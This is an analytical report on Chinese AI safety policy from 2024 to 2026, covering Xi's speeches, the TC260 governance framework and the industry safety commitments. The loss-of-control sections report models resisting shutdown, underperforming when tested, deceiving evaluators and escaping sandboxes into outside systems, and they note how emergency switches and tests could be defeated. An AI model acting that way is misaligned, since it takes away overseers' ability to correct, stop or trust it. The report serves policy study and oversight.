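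Most of the summary concerns competition. Under a headline about self-reliance, Xi said that China must achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "seize the initiative and gain the advantage", as translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. The newsletter's author read the passage on chips as bad news for Nvidia's sales in China. Xi admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies and told officials to face the gap and redouble their efforts. In the same sentence, he asked them to improve AI regulation so that China would keep the initiative in both development and governance.

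Zheng Nanning, a computer vision expert who has rarely discussed large language models in public, lectured at the session. The summary does not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence. Both facts make it less likely that the Politburo had met to discuss the dangers of frontier models.

Ding had said at Davos three months earlier that China would avoid excessive competition. Xi's remarks at home had a different emphasis, though the two positions are compatible, since a country can seek an advantage without racing recklessly.

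The Party spread the summary widely. In May 2025, for example, the Party committee of a secondary school, 陕西师范大学附属中学 (2025), put it first in a bulletin of important articles, ahead of the education ministry's guide to pupils' use of generative AI. In August, the State Council published its AI Plus plan for using AI in nearly every industry. Xi repeated the safety wording a year later in Shanghai.

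### The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030

The legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counted 30 mentions of AI in the plan and found that it was the first five-year plan to include AI safety. A new subject in a five-year plan can change what ministries do, because the plan sets targets for the whole government and officials' careers depend partly on meeting them.

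The draft five-year plan emphasised "orderly" AI development, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The drafters called for better AI regulations but gave no details. They also wanted government offices to deploy AI safely, while the state was increasingly using it for social control and internal security.

The plan's language on technology was much bolder, promising "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The researcher Meicen Sun remarked there that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers had still seen themselves as catching up with the United States. The plan also included safety for the first time, just as China began to aim openly for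 the lead.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026

On 17 July 2026, Xi attended in person for the first time the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai that began in 2018. His audience included the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand. China and the United States were preparing their first government-level AI talks since Trump's return (Vaid 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, for the German broadcaster DW). Hours before Xi's appearance, Trump had accused China on prime-time television of a huge theft of election data (Ma 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*).

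Xi opened with four questions, which he called *shidai zhi wen* (时代之问), the "questions of the era": how people should get along with machines that think, how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit while the divide between rich and poor countries widens. The bilingual text, Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), gives the original wording. Official media took up the questions from this speech. The next day, the Party newspaper Global Times published a commentary on them, *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026). It is unclear whether lower officials had used the same four questions before Xi. The device is older, since Ding recalled in his Davos speech that Xi had posed a "question of our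 times" there in 2017, about what had gone wrong with the world.

Security is the second of Xi's four main points and the only one that directly concerns safety. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asks for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". This list comes almost word for word from the Politburo session of April 2025. Near the end, he adds that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

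Xi ended the paragraph on safety mechanisms by asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint about American restrictions on technology. Elsewhere he praised open-source AI, said China's core AI industries were worth at least a trillion yuan, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also welcomed the founding of WAICO, the China-led AI organization, which had taken place the day before.

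Specialists disagreed about what the safety passages meant. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that "controllable" is an old refrain that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She found the explicit phrase "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) more interesting. In *Forum*, a collection of comments published by DigiChina, she called this Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. He had used the phrase at a Politburo session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general. She still doubted that China's leaders share many AI safety researchers' worry about systems whose goals diverge from those of their makers. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, described human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power.

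In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said she expected stricter tests before release and tighter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. But she took Xi's praise of open source as a sign that China was not ready to give it up.

### Has the leaders' concern grown?

The wording has become more specific. In 2024 the Central Committee promised oversight systems without describing them. In 2025 Xi named monitoring, warning and emergency response, and in 2026 he spoke in public about loss of control. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says leaders used to put safety at the end of their speeches or mention it in passing. She thinks its more prominent place in Shanghai and at a national science conference a few days earlier is a small but real shift.

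One objection is that Party documents attach safety phrases to every important technology, and the plenum decision supports it. In item 14 the Central Committee promised "risk monitoring, early warning, and response systems" for science and technology as a whole, and in item 51 it promised monitoring and early warning for biosafety. The wording that seemed so specific in April 2025 was therefore a standard template applied to AI. Human control was not a new theme either, since Premier Li Qiang had called it a red line at Davos in January 2024, six months before the plenum.

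Counting mentions does not settle the matter, because leaders now talk more about every aspect of AI. They also don't always treat AI as a danger. When the Politburo discussed control of the internet in November 2025, Xi appeared to see AI more as a help to the Party than a threat, according to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025).

The objection is weaker for "loss of control", which is not part of the usual template for food, medicine or supply chains. Xi first used the phrase about technology in general, then about AI within six months. In the WAIC report by Graylin and colleagues, contributor Paul Triolo quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that Xi's safety remarks "could have been written by me". But Alvin Graylin says in the same report that people close to the regulators still understood "safety" mainly as security and control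 of information, and that the risk of losing control of AI was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities.

Xi has expressed growing concern about AI, including a risk he had not previously linked to it in public, but he has not named an agency to deal with that risk or set a deadline. Lu attributes the change to China's technical progress. She argues that leaders could treat the dangers of the most capable models as distant while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, she says, Beijing needs to address the fears of foreign governments and customers if it wants them to accept Chinese leadership.

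## The AI Safety Governance Framework and its revisions, 2024 to 2026

The Central Committee promised in July 2024 to set up oversight of AI safety but did not specify which dangers the oversight should cover. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set them out in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and measures against them, published on 9 September 2024. It published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0, the current one, on 14 September 2026. Each version came out in Chinese and English during China's annual Cybersecurity Week.

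### Who wrote it and what force it has

TC260 led the drafting under the CAC's guidance. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the committee gathered comments from across the AI community on the first version so that industry would accept the result. China's computer emergency response center, which is also under the CAC, released version 2.0 jointly with TC260. Sheehan and Singer found that its acknowledgments included universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Xinhua reported that the drafters of version 3.0 included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology center.

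The Framework is voluntary. Geopolitechs calls it a governance "toolbox" and says its main value was in preparing for more detailed rules. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise companies, so companies should meet it first, and that following it would also win users' trust. The interview appears in Chinese in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) and in English in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

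The filing standard sets a pass mark for harmful answers but has no test for whether an AI assistant spends money without permission. If a company wanted to launch an assistant that can make purchases, an official worried about this risk could ask it questions drawn from the Framework. The company would have good reason to answer, but the official could not fine it merely for departing from the Framework.

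### How the Framework is organized

Each version begins with principles and a classification of risks, followed by technical countermeasures, governance measures for the state and industry, and guidelines for the people who develop and use AI. The text is meant to let readers look up a risk and find the measures against it.

One of the 26 risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is that AI could make it far easier for non-experts to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The technical countermeasures for this risk are to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training data and to get better at tracing what people use AI systems for. TC260 also proposes, as a governance measure, a register of AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold", which it does not specify.

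Version 1.0 has two classes of risk: inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, and application risks, which come from its use. Version 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, for the wider effects on society, and version 3.0 keeps all three. The guidelines in version 1.0 address developers, service providers, users in important sectors and the general public. In version 3.0, TC260 arranges them by activity instead, from developing a model to using an application.

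The principles also put innovation first. Version 1.0 includes an instruction to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". In version 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and the prevention of risk the "starting point and end goal", so officials can claim either aim as fundamental. The practical advice favors innovation somewhat. Officials should tolerate new technology and use regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can test a product under supervision and correct its mistakes. But they should act promptly on dangers to the public, national security or "human survival and development". Wen describes the balance as dynamic, with stricter safeguards for riskier products and lighter ones for the rest.

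### What version 2.0 added

In the year before version 2.0, Chinese companies' open models had spread around the world, and developers had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), a report for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the new version a significant upgrade. Version 1.0 had already promised a "whole-process" approach, so *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), in China Daily, overstates the change when it describes a shift from a static list of risks to managing AI over its whole life cycle. The subjects added in version 2.0 matter more than this shift.

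The most important change is a fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert later explained on the CAC's website that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including "AI breaking loose", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In another commentary on the site, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", China Daily reported. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. The commentators on the CAC's site chose to praise this part of the framework, although praise for an official document is to be expected on an official site.

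TC260 also wrote more about weapons, warning that terrorists might obtain dangerous knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI model looks up documents while it composes an answer. The countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote, excluding sensitive data about weapons from training, is nearly word for word the one from 2024. It does little about retrieval, because a model can look up a paper it never saw in training. Developers would also have to control what the model can search and what it will explain, and test whether those controls work.

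Version 1.0 mentioned employment only in a vague remark about changing views on "employment, fertility, and education". In version 2.0, TC260 wrote that AI lowers the value of labor and significantly reduces demand for traditional work. It was also concerned that people who rely on AI would lose the ability to learn and create independently and become emotionally dependent on systems that imitate human company.

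Version 2.0 introduced a method for grading risks based on how the system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Version 1.0 had called for grading without giving a method. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grading principles and the finer classification of risks account for most of the other changes in the text.

### What version 3.0 added

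TC260 explains in the preface that it issued the third version because AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so errors and attacks that begin in software can now do damage in the physical world. The preface also presents the document as part of the effort to answer the four "questions of the era" that Xi had posed in Shanghai two months earlier. The principle on loss of control repeats the safety mechanisms he listed there, so leaders' phrases reached a technical document quickly. TC260 also promises to study common international norms for "catastrophic" AI risks.

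Version 3.0 gives AI agents their own category, with four groups of risks. A company's purchasing agent could face all four. A thief might steal its login and place orders in its name, or hidden instructions on a seller's web page might divert it from its task. A price-comparison tool might return false figures, which might then stay in the agent's memory and distort later purchases. TC260 devotes a nine-page appendix to managing such risks, longer than the appendices on risk grading and trustworthy AI combined.

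TC260 gives robots and other AI-controlled machines, which it calls embodied AI, a separate category. Bright light or a deliberately altered image can mislead a robot's sensors, and a wrong decision can injure someone. Faults can also spread through a group of machines, such as a fleet of warehouse robots, until the whole system stops.

The May 2026 joint opinions on agents had already asked developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior, according to The Straits Times. They also give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

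TC260 describes three dangers of automated cyberattacks. People with little skill can direct a complex attack in ordinary language. Defenses that rely on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt. An agent with a legitimate goal may also break into another system on its own because doing so helps it finish the task.

TC260 also says that uneven progress in AI is upsetting the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace, a concern that reflects the rivalry with the United States. The day before version 3.0 appeared, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Chinese officials also had reason to worry about models that Chinese users could already obtain. A state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked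 sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter.

**Self-improving AI.** In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models learn, optimize and repeatedly improve themselves. It asks whether the speed and direction of this process might exceed what people can predict and control. This is much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than anything in version 1.0. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newspaper column, cites the warning as evidence of Chinese concern and urges both countries to slow the race and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly. TC260 asks only for "attention and vigilance" in the preface and does not suggest slowing down.

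Version 2.0 added an appendix on trustworthy AI. In that version, the appendix's first item requires human control at critical stages of an AI system, so that people keep the final decision. This is harder to apply when an agent takes thousands of small steps an hour. People who must approve every step will soon do so without looking, but if they approve only the overall goal, they may miss a harmful step.

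### Loss of control through three versions

Version 1.0 lists loss of control last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. TC260 describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries "to seize control from humans". The framework proposes two countermeasures for the ethical risks. The first is to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, which does not address an AI that seeks power. The second is to equip AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors with emergency controls. These could help operators stop a faulty system in a power station, but they would not cover a new model inside a company's laboratory, where an AI able to copy itself might well appear first.

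In version 2.0, TC260 added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it began to gather resources and power. It also made the matching countermeasure more concrete, saying that developers should build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. An emergency switch is useful against an ordinary malfunction but weakest in the situation TC260 describes, because operators would have to notice the leap in time and the AI would have to be unable to disable the switch. If the AI had already copied itself to other computers, switching off the original would not be enough.

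Version 3.0 treats some dangers as present that earlier versions had placed in the future. TC260 now lists "behavior that deviates from expectations" among the inherent flaws of models. To complete a task, a model may take system permissions without authorization, evade safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed passage gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after an order to shut down. Some deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. Others escaped from a test environment and broke into real outside systems to raise their scores.

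The last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American site that hosts AI models. A Chinese model did something similar in August, when Kimi K3, made by the company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

These cases are evidence against relying on version 2.0's emergency switch, at least if the switch is software that the model can edit. A control on separate hardware, or one that cancels the model's access to other systems, would be harder to disable.

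Testing is the other main defense. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that tests should continue throughout a system's life and change as the technology does. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. Outside checks improve on self-assessment alone, because a company that wants to launch a product has a reason to pass it. They do not solve the problem of a model that behaves well only during tests, and TC260 acknowledges in the boxed passage that this makes evaluations less reliable. Testers would need tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use, or a way to examine the model's internal workings.

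Some official experts do not treat the danger as urgent. In a long report on AI safety, the think tank that tested the coding models accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

### Open-weight models through three versions

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. TC260 usually calls such models open-source. Version 1.0 does not discuss their misuse, but it covers the related problem of inherited flaws. Many companies build products by adapting an existing model, so a security flaw in the original passes to every model derived from it. In the same category, it recommends protecting a running model from tampering and stopping it from revealing sensitive data, but neither measure would find an inherited flaw. The general advice to trace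 what people use AI for doesn't help either, because the developer of a downloaded model can't see what its users do.

Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 repeated the point about inherited flaws and added that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The only countermeasure it proposed was stronger assessment of how flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. Such an assessment could protect an honest company that builds on a flawed model, but it would not stop a criminal from training a sound model further on harmful material.

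Version 3.0 describes the technical problem more precisely. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot fix every copy once people have downloaded it. In the same entry, TC260 criticizes closed models because their developers alone set the safety rules and outsiders can hardly audit the models. Both complaints are fair, though the second also suits China, whose companies lead in open models. Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in had just provided an argument for openness. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful for the work.

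TC260 responds in version 3.0 by strengthening safety management of open-source software and supply chains. The state television interviewer who spoke to Wen said the new version also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models, and called these prohibitions red lines. A Chinese hospital or bank would probably respect them, especially if its regulator did, but they would not stop an anonymous user abroad or a criminal in China.

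The measures most likely to work are those a developer takes before releasing a model. The developer can test whether the model remains harmless after attempts to strip its safeguards, and withhold the weights if it does not. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as TC260 has recommended since 2024. A user would then have to supply the missing information, which is harder than stripping the safeguards from a model trained on it, though a skilled group might manage it. Both measures have drawbacks for the developer, because they delay the release or make the model less capable.

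### Grading a hospital agent

The grading method is meant to show how strict a system's safeguards should be. The table applies the three factors to two simple systems and to a hypothetical AI agent that reads patients' records and changes their drug orders in 40 hospitals without waiting for a doctor. The ability to act alone is counted as part of a system's level of intelligence, and the grades in the last column are illustrative.

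| System | Use | Level of intelligence | Scale | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that changes drug orders by itself | Medical treatment, where an error can kill | High, because it plans and acts alone | 40 hospitals | Near the top |
| The same agent, with a doctor approving each change | Medical treatment | Lower, because it only proposes | One ward | Middle |
| Chatbot that tells visitors the opening hours | Harmless information | Low | One hospital | Bottom |

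The hospital could lower the grade by starting in one ward and requiring a doctor's approval. It could not change the first factor, because the agent would still deal with medicines. Regulators would then match the safeguards to the grade. For the agent near the top, they might ask for outside testing, a complete record of its actions and a way to switch immediately to manual ordering. The opening-hours chatbot would need little more than the usual content checks.

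A June 2026 industry guide for assistant-type agents, written by the news website Xinhuanet and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, shows what such safeguards might look like. Its five levels measure how well an agent is protected, whereas TC260's grades measure how dangerous a system could be. The lowest level requires basic legal compliance, and the highest requires resistance to long, sophisticated attacks. According to Xinhuanet's report, the guide requires human review of high-risk operations and does not allow an agent's medical advice to replace a licensed doctor's. The first agent in the table would probably fail both requirements. The guide also recommends giving agents a trusted knowledge base, and Xinhuanet and CAICT suggest using material from Xinhua, Xinhuanet's parent.

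TC260's method works less well for frontier AI. A very capable new model used only by 50 researchers at the company that built it would score high for intelligence but very low for scale, and "research" sounds like a harmless use. If a regulator averaged the three factors, the model might rank below the hospital agent, even though a model able to escape could do so from a single computer. A regulator who went by the worst factor would grade it much more strictly. Sheehan and Singer describe the method in version 2.0 as fairly high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". They note that its drafters want each industry's regulators to adapt it, which suits hospitals and banks better than general-purpose models that belong to no single industry.

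### From guidance to standards

One objection to the Framework is that its countermeasures are vague and voluntary. "Strengthen assessment," for example, doesn't specify a test, a pass mark or who should carry it out. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology center, acknowledged some of this on state television, saying that regular professional testing was still missing and urgently needed for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

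TC260 has used the Framework as a plan for standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it released a draft list of existing and future standards needed to implement the Framework. Concordia AI noted that these plans included frontier risks. The mandatory labeling standard followed within the year. Version 1.0 had called for both kinds of label, so this part of the guidance became binding in about twelve months. The Framework was only partly responsible, because the 2023 rules on deepfakes already required some labels.

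TC260 also discussed emotional dependence in version 2.0, three months before regulators published the draft companion chatbot rules. The CAC was behind both documents, so the Framework may have reflected the regulator's existing plans more than it influenced them. Either way, it would have been useful to a company trying to predict the next rule.

On 22 September 2025, days after version 2.0 was released, TC260 issued an emergency response guide for AI incidents. The guide filled part of the gap that the national emergency plan had left that February. It does not cover frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, another issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. Three days later TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading AI risks. That standard could turn the three grading factors into criteria that officials apply uniformly.

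TC260 turned next to agents, making their safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards in its 2026 work plan. It proposed eight agent standards in the spring, and aisafetychina expects the first to be a basic security framework and others to cover how agents connect and work together. The committee's new working group on AI safety standards, led by Zhou Bowen, brings people who study frontier risks into the body that drafts the standards.

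The objection is therefore overstated for labels, companion chatbots and, increasingly, agents, but it still holds for the largest dangers. The register proposed in 2024 would have covered AI systems above a computing threshold whether or not the public could use them, but the filing rules still apply only to public services. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one, and that Beijing gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks. They also think detailed work on countermeasures may be starting to give substance to safety language that had been mostly symbolic. For loss of control, giving that language substance would require a standard that specifies which dangerous behaviors to test for and what result should stop a release.

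## The safety commitments of 17 Chinese companies, December 2024

On 24 December 2024, three months after TC260 published the first version of the Framework, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments. Unlike the Framework, the Commitments are promises by the companies, although a state think tank drafted them. Much of the wording resembles that of an international pledge 16 companies made in Seoul seven months earlier.

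### From Seoul to Beijing

Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul pledge on 21 May 2024, at the second international AI safety summit. Companies that signed the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, promised to manage severe risks from their most capable models and, before the next summit in France, to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do so. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta signed. The only Chinese signatory was Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), a developer of language models. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, highlighted China and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies had agreed to hold back models that were too dangerous.

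*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organizers wanted more Chinese companies to sign and approached several before the summit. Singer thinks the companies that stayed out did not necessarily lack interest, but he does not explain why they didn't sign.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, drafted the Chinese text and released it through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. The Commitments therefore came from the part of the government that promotes industry, unlike the Framework, which came from the part that regulates online content.

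### Who signed

The signatories include most of China's best-known AI developers:

- **Large technology companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business
- **Newer developers of language models:** DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- **Older AI companies:** iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm
- **Security and telecoms:** 360 Security, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

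Some of the 17 companies' names are hard to recognize in English. In one translation of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu. DeepSeek signed about a month before its reasoning model made it famous, so it was not responding to the foreign scrutiny that followed.

Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan, three other developers of large language models, did not sign. Moonshot's absence matters most because its Kimi models later became some of the most capable in China. Leaders of companies that did not sign may still care about safety. For example, StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a July 2025 statement by Chinese and foreign scientists that called for verifiable red lines on AI behavior.

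### The six promises

Each company promises to put a named leader in charge of AI safety, set up specialist teams and manage risks from development through to use. It also promises to set "realistic safety risk baselines" (minimum levels of safety that it chooses for itself) and to take "appropriate" measures when it releases open-source models. The Seoul text has no equivalent line on open source. The issue matters more in China because so many of its leading developers publish their models' weights.

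**Testing.** Companies promise to red-team their models, or deliberately try to make them fail, before each release or update. For large models, testers should concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. This description covers a test of whether a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, but not a test of whether it helps someone make a weapon, although a company could add one. Singer writes that both pledges promise red-teaming to identify severe threats, but only the Seoul text specifies such threats.

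**Data protection.** The companies promise to detect and deal with data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material in a model's training data. They also promise to encrypt business data, restrict access to it and stop models from revealing trade secrets, private information or documents that users have uploaded.

**Infrastructure security.** Signatories will monitor the hardware and software their AI systems run on and carry out regular penetration tests, which are simulated break-ins. They also need an emergency plan that assigns responsibility and provides for improvements after an incident.

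**Transparency.** Companies will publish their safety measures and explain each model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They can warn the public about risks in a model's documentation or terms of service.

In the last commitment, the companies promise to research the risks of new applications, especially agents and robots, and to share their findings. The risks listed are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". The last of these is the closest the Commitments come to mentioning loss of control, and the companies promise only to research it.

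The 2023 rules already required checks on the training data and answers of public chatbots. The companies went beyond these rules by promising to appoint a safety leader, publish safety measures and study new risks.

### What the Seoul text has and the Commitments lack

The Seoul text has eight numbered paragraphs. The table compares each with the closest passage in the Commitments.

| Seoul paragraph | Closest Chinese promise |
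|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training; consider outside evaluations | Manage risks throughout development and use; red-team before release. No mention of outside evaluators |
| II. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable, explain them and monitor how close a model is | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no definition |
| III. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights | Outline measures to reduce risks. No mention of weights |
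| IV. Decide in advance what to do if a model crosses a threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy it | None |
| V. Keep investing in the ability to do all this | Research on frontier safety |
| VI. Assign internal roles, responsibilities and resources | A named safety leader and specialist teams |
| VII. Publish how the company is carrying out its promises; share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as its government | Publish safety measures and each model's limits |
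| VIII. Explain how outsiders help to assess risks and check the company's adherence | A general promise to accept the oversight of "all stakeholders" |

The two texts are closest on internal organization and transparency. The Chinese text goes into more detail on protecting data and infrastructure, as Singer notes, and it covers ordinary AI products as well as frontier models. But it leaves out the Seoul pledge's central mechanism, which links a test result to a decision.

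Suppose a company testing an open-weight model before release finds that it gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen, and tries but fails to remove this ability. If the company had signed the Seoul pledge and set a sensible threshold for biological weapons, it would have to withhold the model or break the pledge. A company that had signed only the Commitments could publish the model with a warning in the documentation and argue that it had kept all six promises. Critics could reply that a warning is not an "appropriate" measure for open source, but they would have no agreed threshold to cite.

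The Seoul promise also has weaknesses. Companies set their own thresholds, judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them, and may change their approach as long as they explain why.

The Chinese drafters probably did not overlook thresholds. When CAICT followed up with the signatories in early 2025, it referred them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Concordia AI. In its January 2026 report, CAICT advised companies to decide how much frontier risk they would accept, and cited OpenAI's policy of deploying only models rated at medium risk or below. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost the economy. Officials were also trying to show that they would not repeat the COVID-era crackdown on technology companies. This explanation fits the text's origin in the industry ministry's think tank. If it is right,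 concern for growth weakened the pledge where it would have restricted companies most.

### Later signatories and the revision of July 2025

MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported that the American companies Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time. The list then had 20 companies, three of them Chinese, and CAICT still counted 20 that September. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed by November 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a status table from the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks. The table listed Zhipu's safety framework as published, with implementation in progress. Shortly before, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* had judged that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul promises.

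On 26 July 2025, CAICT and other members of CnAISDA, China's new AI safety association, released an updated version of the Chinese pledge at WAIC in Shanghai. Five more companies had signed by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. That brought the total to 22. It was the same in January 2026, so Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan had still not joined.

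Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference found the first five promises unchanged. The revised sixth promise covers the prevention of risks in "frontier fields", including misuse in high-risk situations, but does not define those risks. A new seventh promise concerns international dialogue, sharing good practice and teaching people AI skills. Concordia AI sees slightly more emphasis on frontier safety in the new version. However, the revision is weaker on loss of control, because the drafters removed the references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements". They also did not mention weapons, although Yu Xiaohui warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

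### Reporting without checking

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the Commitments, including how they organized their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. In July, 18 companies disclosed their practices, and CAICT and the AIIA published 43 examples on a website. The examples cover team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI found them fairly generic and of little use for judging any one company.

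At least four of the 22 signatories therefore disclosed nothing in that round, which may explain why sources disagree about DeepSeek. AI Frontiers calls it conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments, while Concordia AI says the five newcomers joined the original 17. DeepSeek could have remained a signatory without taking part in the new round.

Nobody outside the companies appears to have verified the disclosures. In its statement on the revised text, CAICT promised to promote the pledge through disclosure and "test verification". Six months later it was still recommending such testing as a future step for the industry, partly to check that the companies' disclosures were true. CAICT already had some of the tools, including a safety benchmark of over a million test items that it and the AIIA run with more than 30 other organizations. The benchmark's 2025 edition has a section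 on frontier risks. The Commitments do not require companies to take the benchmark or publish their scores, and they set no penalty for breaking a promise.

### Convergence or a cheap promise

Singer reads the Commitments as a sign that rival industries were converging. Some phrases are identical to ones in the Seoul text, and he thinks the Chinese drafters took direct inspiration from it. He also sees a pattern in which China produces its own version of an international idea before accepting the original. For example, it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. Concordia AI called the Commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

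Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul list in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI did, but the larger companies stayed out of the Seoul agreement, which had the stricter terms.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that Singer mistakes shared vocabulary for shared aims, and that the companies understand the pledge as a Party-led project. He asked three Chinese chatbots about exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and instead praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Zhipu had signed the Seoul pledge, so a company can take part in international safety efforts and still censor its models. But the Commitments don't mention socialist values or political content. Colville's evidence shows what else Chinese companies must do in the name of safety, but it doesn't show whether they also take frontier risks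 seriously.

The state's role can support either reading. A company that signs a text drafted by a ministry's think tank may only want to stay on good terms with the ministry, so its signature is weak evidence that it believes in the commitments. But official backing may give the promises more force later. Singer points out that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an industry pledge, and that this work became a foundation for the binding rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

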